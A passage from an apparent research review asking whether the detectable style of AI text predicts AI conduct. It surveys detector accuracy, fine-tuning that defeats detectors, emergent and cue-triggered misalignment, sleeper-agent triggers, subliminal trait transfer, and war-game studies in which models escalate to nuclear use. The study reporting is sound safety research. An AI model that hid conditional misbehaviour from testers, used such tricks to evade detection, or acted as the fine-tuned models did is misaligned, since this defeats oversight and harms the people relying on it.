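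A reasonable test for choosing between the two readings is whether the missing information would change what the reader does. A stock detail in a short story makes no such difference, but an omitted drawback or an unsupported promise often does when someone relies on the text to make a decision. Those two features are therefore hard to dismiss as style. However, they are faults in the quality of advice, and many human advisers oversell too, so they don't show that a system would do something people almost never do.

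### General-purpose models as detectors

IdeaLens flags fewer stories by models released after June 2026, when its training documents end. It flagged 97.0% of stories by five older models, but only 62.8% of those by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 51.2% of those by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The newer models' ideas may have become more like people's, or they may differ in ways that IdeaLens never learned. Results from ProseLens show that the second explanation is possible. ProseLens flagged only 17.2% of Fable 5.1's stories while Pangram flagged 99.2%, so a trained detector can miss a difference in wording that still exists.

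In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested language models with no special training as detectors. They gave the models one document at a time, without web access or examples, and asked who had supplied the ideas and who had written the words. The models also had to quote their evidence and explain it. Ten models judged documents from 24 benchmarks, and 72 models judged a sample of 860 documents.

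Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected about 97% of wholly machine-written texts. Gemini 4 Carbon also wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%.

GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified the source of the ideas 90% of the time, and IdeaLens did so 87% of the time. Both figures are equally weighted averages over the four combinations of human or machine ideas with human or machine words. The next table shows how often four detectors identified the source of the ideas in the sample of 860.

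| Source of the ideas | Source of the words | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Person | Machine | 99.3% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| Machine | Person | 98.0% | 72.0% | 30.0% | 68.0% |
| Machine | Machine | 89.2% | 91.3% | 90.6% | 83.8% |

The third row covers the 50 stories from the IdeaLens experiment, so they make up a quarter of every average. On the other three rows, Sol and Argon both average about 96%. Argon's overall figure falls to 79.5% only because it attributed the ideas in 35 of the 50 stories to people. The exact ranking of the detectors therefore depends heavily on these 50 stories.

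The general result is better supported, because these models did not learn the task from Pangram's labels and still separated ideas from words about as well as IdeaLens did. Their reasons also overlapped with the features that Rajendhran and colleagues found, since the models treated precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas, and openly stated themes and morals as a sign of machine ideas.

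Memory of the benchmarks doesn't seem to explain the results. On 200 stories newer than the models' training data, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Dates in the text don't seem to explain the results either, though they could have helped the models identify human documents, since anything from before 2022 is probably human. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three leading models changed at most four verdicts each on either question, no more than when they judged the same text twice.

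Detection has improved quickly along with the models. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both the words and the ideas right for 27% of the sample, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability. So far, better models have been better detectors, although Sadasivan and colleagues had expected them to make detection harder.

Desai and colleagues also asked models to identify the company whose model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but did much worse on texts from eight smaller developers. Some of the texts were news articles that the models had written from only a topic and a length. According to the detectors' explanations, OpenAI's models pointed out gaps in the evidence and avoided inventing specifics, while Google's invented named sources and quotations.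 These descriptions need checking because they come from models explaining their own answers. If they are right, models given the same instructions differed in whether they made up for missing facts by inventing them. That difference is hard to call style, because an invented quotation misleads readers however well the article imitates human prose.

Pangram has links to both 2026 studies. It supplied the training labels for IdeaLens and gave research credits to both teams. Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs is a coauthor of the November study, and Jenna Russell, who worked on both studies, is also a coauthor of Pangram 4's technical report. The November results don't favor Pangram's product, since they show general-purpose models matching it at a lower price. Sol cost $27 for 1,000 documents, while Pangram cost $376. The links matter more where a study treats Pangram's verdict as the correct answer.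 On 1,000 recent news articles, leading models agreed with Pangram 93–98% of the time, but nobody has independently confirmed who wrote the articles, so the models and Pangram could be making the same mistakes.

### What survives rewriting and translation

If a model's habits were only a matter of word choice, rewriting its text should remove them. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* by comparing models with one another instead of with people. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek), all given the same prompts. The classifier identified which chatbot wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

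Shuffling the words in each answer barely lowered the accuracy, so much of the signal was in the words themselves. But when another language model rephrased or translated the answers, a classifier still identified the source more than 90% of the time, and it did well above chance even on summaries. To check that the classifier doesn't find large differences where there are none, Sun and colleagues tried to separate answers that one model had produced with different random sampling methods. They could do so only slightly better than chance.

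Some difference other than word choice evidently survives rephrasing, but it need not be a difference in judgement. A rephrased answer keeps its points, their order and the amount of detail. Sun and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to give long, detailed explanations and Claude more concise ones. Length of explanation is partly a matter of wording and partly a matter of ideas, and would affect few decisions.

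The comparison between models also has a consequence for people. A classifier told ChatGPT's original answers from Claude's 99.3% of the time. The best possible error is (1 − TV)/2, so the TV between the two is at least 2 × 0.993 − 1, or 0.986. TV obeys the triangle inequality:

TV(ChatGPT, Claude) ≤ TV(ChatGPT, people) + TV(people, Claude)

At least one of the two distances on the right must therefore be 0.493 or more. This holds for any group of people, so it doesn't depend on which human texts are chosen for comparison. On those prompts, the two chatbots could not both have closely imitated the same people, at least in their whole texts.

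Human writers can also be identified from their text. In the November study, Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of a separate set of private reviews while keeping their meaning, the share of authors that two models could name fell from about 41% to about 15%. People differ in what they choose to say as well as in how they say it, so habits that survive rewriting don't by themselves separate machines from people. The IdeaLens results are stronger evidence because they concern features that many machine documents share and few human ones have.

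### From ideas to decisions

Of the documents in these experiments, peer reviews come closest to recording a decision, because a reviewer usually recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. IdeaLens's detection rates show that models and people make different kinds of points about papers, but not whether they would reject different papers. Two reviewers may both recommend rejection, one because the sample is small and the other because a comparison is missing.

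A match in ideas is no better at predicting how a model will act. A model that writes up a person's plan usually passes IdeaLens because the person supplied the ideas. The same model may have to make its own decisions when it controls the charity's bank account, and an essay outline doesn't show which invoices it would pay.

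## Experiments that change style and conduct independently

If a model's detectable style and its conduct had a common cause, deliberately changing one should also change the other. Some researchers have changed how models write and measured how often detectors identify the text as machine-written. Others have changed how models behave by training them on a narrow set of bad examples, then tested them with questions on unrelated subjects.

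### Imitating an author from a few samples

In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on human writing, plain machine writing and machine imitations of particular authors. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. For the imitations, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. For the plain writing, Epoch then gave the same model a short request for a piece on that subject, such as a story about a lost dog. This produced 297 machine passages of each kind.

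| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain machine passages missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors missed an average of 38 imitations, or about 13%, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Some of these misses were passages that Pangram or GPTZero labelled as partly human, which Epoch counted as misses. Counting them as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6%. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations and 12% of Claude's, though each figure is based on only 33 passages.

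Even the imitations are far from human text. Pangram flagged 90% of them and none of the human passages, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two is at least about 0.9, or 0.75 for scientific writing alone. The human passages came from the authors the models were imitating, so a poor choice of comparison texts can't explain these gaps.

When Epoch changed only the prompt and left each model's parameters the same, Pangram's detection rate on scientific writing fell from 100% to 75%. The detection rate therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a user can lower it by providing five samples of someone's prose. Epoch didn't measure decisions, so its test doesn't show whether a model that imitates a blogger's prose also gives the advice the blogger would give.

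### Training on an author's books

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, can change style much more. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared it with prompting in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. For prompting, they gave three leading models 20 sample excerpts by an author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what to write. For fine-tuning, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors.

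1. They bought the author's complete works and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt.
3. The copy learned to produce the author's excerpt from the description.
4. It then wrote a new excerpt from the description of a passage that the researchers had kept out of its training.

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models contributed one excerpt, so 3% is a single text and the true rate could be as high as about 17%, which would still be a large drop. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes strongly preferred human imitations of the authors to the prompted excerpts, but they chose the fine-tuned excerpts as closer to the author's style in an estimated 74% of comparisons.

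Fine-tuning on books resembles pre-training, because in both the model learns to predict what a person wrote. The result fits the earlier evidence that much of a chatbot's recognisable style comes from post-training. But it concerns wording more than ideas, because both sets of machine excerpts followed the content of a passage by a human author. IdeaLens usually classifies such text as human anyway.

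Chakrabarty and colleagues measured detection, style, writing quality and cost, but not decisions, so their study doesn't show whether a copy of GPT-4o that writes like a novelist would handle a duplicate invoice differently from the original. Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of $81 per author. If a developer can get a low detection rate that cheaply by training on prose alone, the low rate is weak evidence that the system behaves like a human.

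Training for style may have side effects on conduct. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on authors' books led them to reproduce copyrighted text they had previously withheld. The position paper *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) had already warned that tuning a model to a personal style might accidentally break its safety training.

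### Narrow training with broad effects

In other experiments, researchers tried to change a model's conduct. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among these answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and have since produced it with bad advice in several other fields.

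How strongly it appears depends on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, on questions outside the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, their score is

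(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

The score is the share of the possible increase that occurred, so a rise from 50% to 70% scores 0.4. Average scores across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, which suggests that the bad answers caused the increase. The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may not mean the model is robust, because the fine-tuning method left a large part of its unusual architecture unchanged.

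A single overall rate can hide such changes. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions from Betley's group, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Two fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour. Researchers who measure conduct with a few questions can therefore miss a change, just as a detector can miss a difference in wording.

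These experiments did not hold style constant. The share of coherent answers fell in every model, by as much as 26.5 percentage points, and a reader would notice some of the incoherence. Two models, including Ministral-3-14B, also lost more than five points on tests of general ability, so part of Ministral's high score may reflect incompetence. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that training on insecure code makes answers to general questions more code-like as well as more harmful.

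Zhang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with text written by people. They built two training sets from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. Both sets caused misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. So imitating human text more closely on one subject can make a model's conduct worse on others. The conduct is worse than that of a carefully trained assistant, but it may be no less human, since plenty of people give bad advice.

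The format of the training examples, which is a matter of style by most definitions, can affect how far bad conduct spreads, as can their content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to someone seeking help. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also found that bad conduct spreads most to questions that the original model represents internally in much the same way as the training examples. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training examples in these representations was −0.73.

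### Bad conduct that appears only on cue

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted hidden triggers in models. Later experiments showed that models can also learn triggers from incidental features of their training data.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers, as might happen if some bad examples slipped into a developer's training data. They then asked the models eight questions 100 times each, including one about how to make money quickly. In a second version of the test, they added a standing instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python text string.

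| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No coding instruction, up to 90% insecure code in training | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
| Coding instruction, 20% insecure code in training | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding instruction, 90% insecure code in training | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The instruction specifies only the format of the answer. Few people would give malicious advice because they were asked to answer in a template, so this behavior is both harmful and unlike a human's. A tester who asked the same questions without the template would have seen almost none of it.

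In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. By the rule of three, 800 answers to the usual questions with none misaligned would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the misalignment rate for those questions, but the bound would not apply to questions about fishing trips.

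Common remedies hid the problem without removing it. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code. A second remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a note to each bad training example that presents the behaviour as acceptable in that case, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. This prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but notes of a similar form could trigger them later, even if the new note had the opposite meaning. Training the model on its own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, generally made these failures rarer but did not eliminate them.

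These experiments bear on the rare-decision objection because they show how a model can look safe in some situations and act very differently in others. The model doesn't need a hidden plan, like those discussed in the debate over deceptive imitators, because it can simply learn one behaviour for one kind of input and another for the rest. But the researchers trained the models on deliberately bad examples, so the experiments don't show that a pure imitator of people would learn to switch behaviour in this way.

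### Traits that pass through numbers

In the experiments above, anyone who read the training data closely enough could find something wrong with it. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a trait passes between models through data that looks unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed this procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love some animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
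2. The researchers discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining continuations.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal and count how often it names the teacher's.

With a teacher that favored wolves, the share of the student's answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in one test. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training, the share fell to about 13%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains a small add-on to the network. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*,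 dispute this because they observed subliminal learning when training all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues' original finding held only when teacher and student shared a base model. They proposed that this is because two networks with the same starting parameters respond to an adjustment in the same way. If fine-tuning makes the teacher prefer owls, it also slightly alters the numbers the teacher produces. Training a student that started out identical to reproduce those numbers pushes its parameters in a similar direction, so it comes to prefer owls too.

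Tang and colleagues found that the effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting point, but that this is not necessary. They trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference, and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than any control was, and by how much the typical student in that group exceeded its own control.

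| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All four shares are far above chance. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at language in general. A shared starting point mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, which carries more information than the teacher's finished text. In that setting, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers use related methods to train small models from large ones.

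Part of the signal is just how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the first numbers in those lists, which removed any pattern in their order. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Small differences in frequency add up over thousands of lists, as a slight preference for a phrase does over many texts.

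Subliminal learning is a counterexample to the assumption, often made in the style argument, that a difference that looks meaningless must be harmless. A small excess of certain numbers means nothing to a reader but can still carry a disposition to another model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that other researchers have passed on hidden triggers as well as preferences in this way. The disposition may also change in transfer, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

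But these experiments don't show that every quirk of machine prose carries a disposition. They compare one model with another, not models with people, and most of the evidence concerns favourite animals, trees and colours. The numbers affect only a model that trains on them, so people don't acquire a chatbot's preferences by reading its stock phrases. A company that trains its next model on the chatbot's answers might still pass those preferences on, even after filtering out every explicit mention of them.

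### Whether detectability and conduct move together

Some experiments have made text much harder to detect without trying to change the model's conduct, and others have changed conduct without trying to affect detectability. The results do not show that the untargeted property stayed the same in either case. Apparently no published study has applied both a text detector and a test of conduct to the same models before and after such a change. Pangram would probably flag GPT-4o's answers as machine-written both before and after training on insecure code, in which case its verdicts would not reflect the change in conduct.

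*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) comes fairly close to studying style and conduct together. It tested a detector on 600 texts from eight versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, taken from different stages of training. The detector was right about 97.33% of the base model's texts and all of the texts from some later versions. Developers also shape a model's conduct during post-training, so the text became slightly easier to recognise over the same stages that should have made the model safer. But if the texts were divided equally among the versions, the difference is two texts out of 75, and the comparison measured only detection.

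A direct test would need four versions of one model: the original, one fine-tuned to write like a charity's staff, one fine-tuned on bad payment decisions, and one fine-tuned on both. Each would write memos about the same invoices and decide which to pay. Some invoices would have odd formats or offer unusual opportunities for fraud. The view that the difference is harmless style would gain support if the version trained only on staff writing produced memos that passed as human but made the same payments as the original. If its payments changed too, developers could not assume that changing a model's style is safe.

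## People and models given the same decisions

Researchers can compare how people and models behave, without reading their prose, by giving both the same decision and counting their choices. Several studies have done this, though most of those with human participants used models that are now several generations old. This section starts with conversation because a model can already pass as a person there without making any decision that matters.

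### Passing as a person in conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's imitation game with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each of 1,023 games, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After at most five minutes, the judge decided which was the person.

| System | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
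|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona instructions were to write like a quiet 19-year-old who likes internet culture, use some slang, leave out full stops, keep most answers under five words and not claim wide knowledge. They doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an easier version of the test, in which judges met one partner at a time. Judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and correctly identified real people as human 67% of the time.

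In the two-partner version of the Turing test, judges would pick a perfect imitator as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they would have been right in 73% of games if they had reversed every verdict. This shows that the model's conversations differed from the human ones and that the judges misinterpreted the difference.

The judges' most common reasons for their verdicts concerned linguistic style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks can't fully explain the model's success, because it had to seem more human than the actual person in each game. But a person who writes carefully could lose to a model that writes slang, so their argument isn't conclusive. Most judges made small talk, and nobody had to make a decision with consequences, so the result is weak evidence about conduct. Judges were most accurate when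 they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either.

### Answers with little or no prose

Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, used tasks in which style is less visible. People and models wrote captions for images, named three things in an image, or held a conversation. In another task, the researchers recorded people's eye movements as they looked at an image, and models predicted such movements. Human judges then saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a person or a machine. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples did the same. The table shows the lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) calculated from their verdicts.

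| Task | Human judges | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Conversation | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Naming three things in an image | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Eye movements | 0.13 | 0.59 |

The conversation classifier saw only single sentences, while the human judges read whole exchanges. People did better than the classifier on one further task, naming the main colour in an image.

*Can You Spot the Bot?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a later edition of the study with 636 human participants, 37 models and 1,916 human judges. One task was to answer a word with the first word that came to mind. The classifier identified 91% of the machine answers, while human judges identified 47%, slightly below chance.

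Prose style can't explain these gaps, because an associated word has no sentence structure and a path of eye movements has no words. The gaps aren't alarming either. Several of the models were image-labelling programs that nobody had designed to imitate people, and it matters little which object a system names first. The study does show that human judges can be close to chance at telling people from models even when their responses differ greatly.

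The judges also did much better when they could ask their own questions. In a live version with GPT-3.5, they identified the machine every time. But questioning doesn't always work, since judges later failed to identify GPT-4.5 as the machine when it had a good persona and they had five minutes to question it.

### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people's choices with those of language models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first study with 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall result against a moral rule. The models either predicted what a person would do or gave advice.

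When self-interest was at stake, the models were more altruistic than people. In the other dilemmas they showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing to acting. Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in a second study with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so those models' decisions could depend on how the question was phrased. People showed no such tendency, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

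Suppose a treasurer asks a model, "Should I pay this invoice?" and it answers "no". If she asks, "Should I hold this invoice?" and it answers "no" again, it has given her opposite advice about the same payment. Both answers are a single word, so the difference is in the model's conduct, not its style.

Whether the omission bias makes a model more dangerous depends on the decision. A bias toward doing nothing is safer when the alternative is sending money to a stranger, but more dangerous when a treasurer has found signs of fraud and is deciding whether to report them. In both cases, a developer who predicted the model's advice from how often people choose to do nothing would get it wrong.

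Models share some human inconsistencies. People are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they have to push the victim themselves. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced this effect. The bias towards "no" is stronger evidence of a difference between models and people because the human participants lacked it.

Results of this kind can be fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be relied on. Their criticism applies less to Cheung and colleagues' second study, which measured the effect of phrasing on both models and people.

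A study's procedure can also hide a difference between people and models. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from earlier studies, worded exactly as people had seen them. Occasionally a model declined to choose, saying that an AI has no moral preferences, so the researchers told it to pick one of the options. That makes sense for comparing preferences, but declining to decide is also behavior, and the follow-up prompt removes it from the results.

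### A simulated crisis with human experts

The closest comparison on a high-stakes decision is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national-security experts formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with instructions to simulate a team of people accurately. Each model played 80 games in each version of the set-up.

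1. Chinese militia vessels surround an American carrier group. The team sets rules for when to fire and for how to use a new AI-enabled weapon.
2. The president uses the weapon whatever the team recommended, and it misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The team chooses a response, with options that range from diplomacy to invasion.

The two moves offered 21 possible actions in total. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models' overall choices were also much closer to the experts' than random play would have been.

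"About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams, the 95% confidence interval for an action that half of them chose extends about 14 percentage points either way, so the true rates for some of the matched actions could differ by ten points or more. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions. This doesn't support the assumption that more capable models imitate people better, but three models from one company are a small sample.

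All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more, but only to select targets. After the accident, all three models were more likely than the experts to increase weapons production.

The models also differed in how one move related to the next. The table shows how often a team acted aggressively in the second move.

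| | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Human teams that began with restraint were more likely than the models to continue with it. But the human figure of 65% has a plausible range of 50% to 78%, which overlaps the intervals for all three models.

Having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write out a discussion among the team before deciding also changed their answers. Their aggressiveness moved closer to the experts', but the number of actions they chose moved further away. The discussions were poor imitations of real ones because the simulated experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to argue their way to an agreement.

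The experts were also playing a game, so the study shows only how people and models play when they have the same briefing. Few other studies make this comparison.

### Nuclear simulations without human players

Crisis simulations with newer models have no human comparison group. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The list included eight kinds of concession, and no model ever chose one.

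These results look very unlike human conduct. No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba. But real leaders expect to live with the consequences of their decisions. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side wins by gaining enough territory. People might also use nuclear weapons freely under those rules, and only a test with human players could show how often they would. Payne adds that the historical record may mislead too, because few crises in the past eighty years were severe enough to test leaders' restraint.

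The comparisons between conditions are more informative because they need no human players. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have made it seem far more restrained.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for one-off recommendations in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The scenarios covered crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the models gave about 380,000 answers across the scenarios and their variations. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most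 often, in 1.9% of its answers. This study also compares models with one another, not with people.

The 1.9% figure is far below Payne's 95% partly because a game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side independently used nuclear weapons with a probability of 1.9% on every turn, about 46% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the different models, the scoring and the pressure that builds during a game. Neither figure is a general rate at which models use nuclear weapons, and a human rate from one format would be no guide to the rate in the other.

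Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of what a model tends to choose, and a fair comparison with people needs many runs.

### Why matching averages is not enough

A model can come close to the average human choice, yet many copies of it can still behave very differently from a group of people. Suppose a charity's director orders 100 clerks to hide a false invoice from the auditors. If 5% of people would refuse such an order, about five of the clerks would refuse, while 100 copies of a model that never refuses it would all comply.

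| | 100 people | 100 copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of obedience | 95% | 100% |
| Expected number of refusers | 5 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one refuser | 99.4% | 0% |

The last figure for people assumes that they decide independently, so the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The TV between one person's choice and one copy's is only 0.05, but if every refuser tells the auditors, the fraud almost always fails with human clerks and always succeeds with the copies. Many safeguards in institutions also need only one person brave enough to act.

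A typical experiment could easily miss the difference. If researchers tested 100 people and ran the model 100 times, they would expect five refusals in one group and none in the other. Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test, gives that result a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers might well report no significant difference between people and the model.

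Adding randomness to the model fixes only part of this. If each copy refuses each order independently with a probability of 5%, the copies match people on any single order. But the same people tend to refuse each time. If the director gives 20 such orders, five of the 100 clerks might refuse all 20 while the other 95 refuse none. About 64% of the copies would refuse at least once, and practically none would refuse every time. The total variation distance (TV) between the clerks and the copies is zero for any single order and 0.64 for the full record of 20.

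A model's average choice can match people's even when its individual choices match nobody's. If half of people give a stranger nothing out of £100 and the other half give £50, the average gift is £25. A model that always gives £25 has the same average, but none of these people gives that amount. In an early comparison using economic games, published in 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices were within the human range but often towards its generous end. A model can therefore make choices that are plausible for one person without reproducing how choices vary across the population.

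Some evidence suggests that models' choices vary less than people's. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked four early models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The models broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving more lives and putting humans before pets, but tended to apply them more rigidly. A model that nearly always chooses what most people choose agrees with the majority but fails to reflect the minority who choose differently.

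A developer might try to restore the minority by giving each copy a different character. In their crisis game, Lamparth and colleagues varied the players' age, gender and profession, and then described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. None of this had a statistically significant effect on the models' choices, although a persona did change how human GPT-4.5 seemed in conversation. The models and tasks were different, and current models may follow such descriptions better. Still, the two results suggest that a model can play a character convincingly without making decisions that fit it.

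Uniformity is sometimes an advantage. If the model is firmly disposed to refuse the director's order, all 100 copies refuse, which is a better record than people's. But when the model is wrong, none of the copies differs enough from the others to object.

### Whether stated choices predict actions

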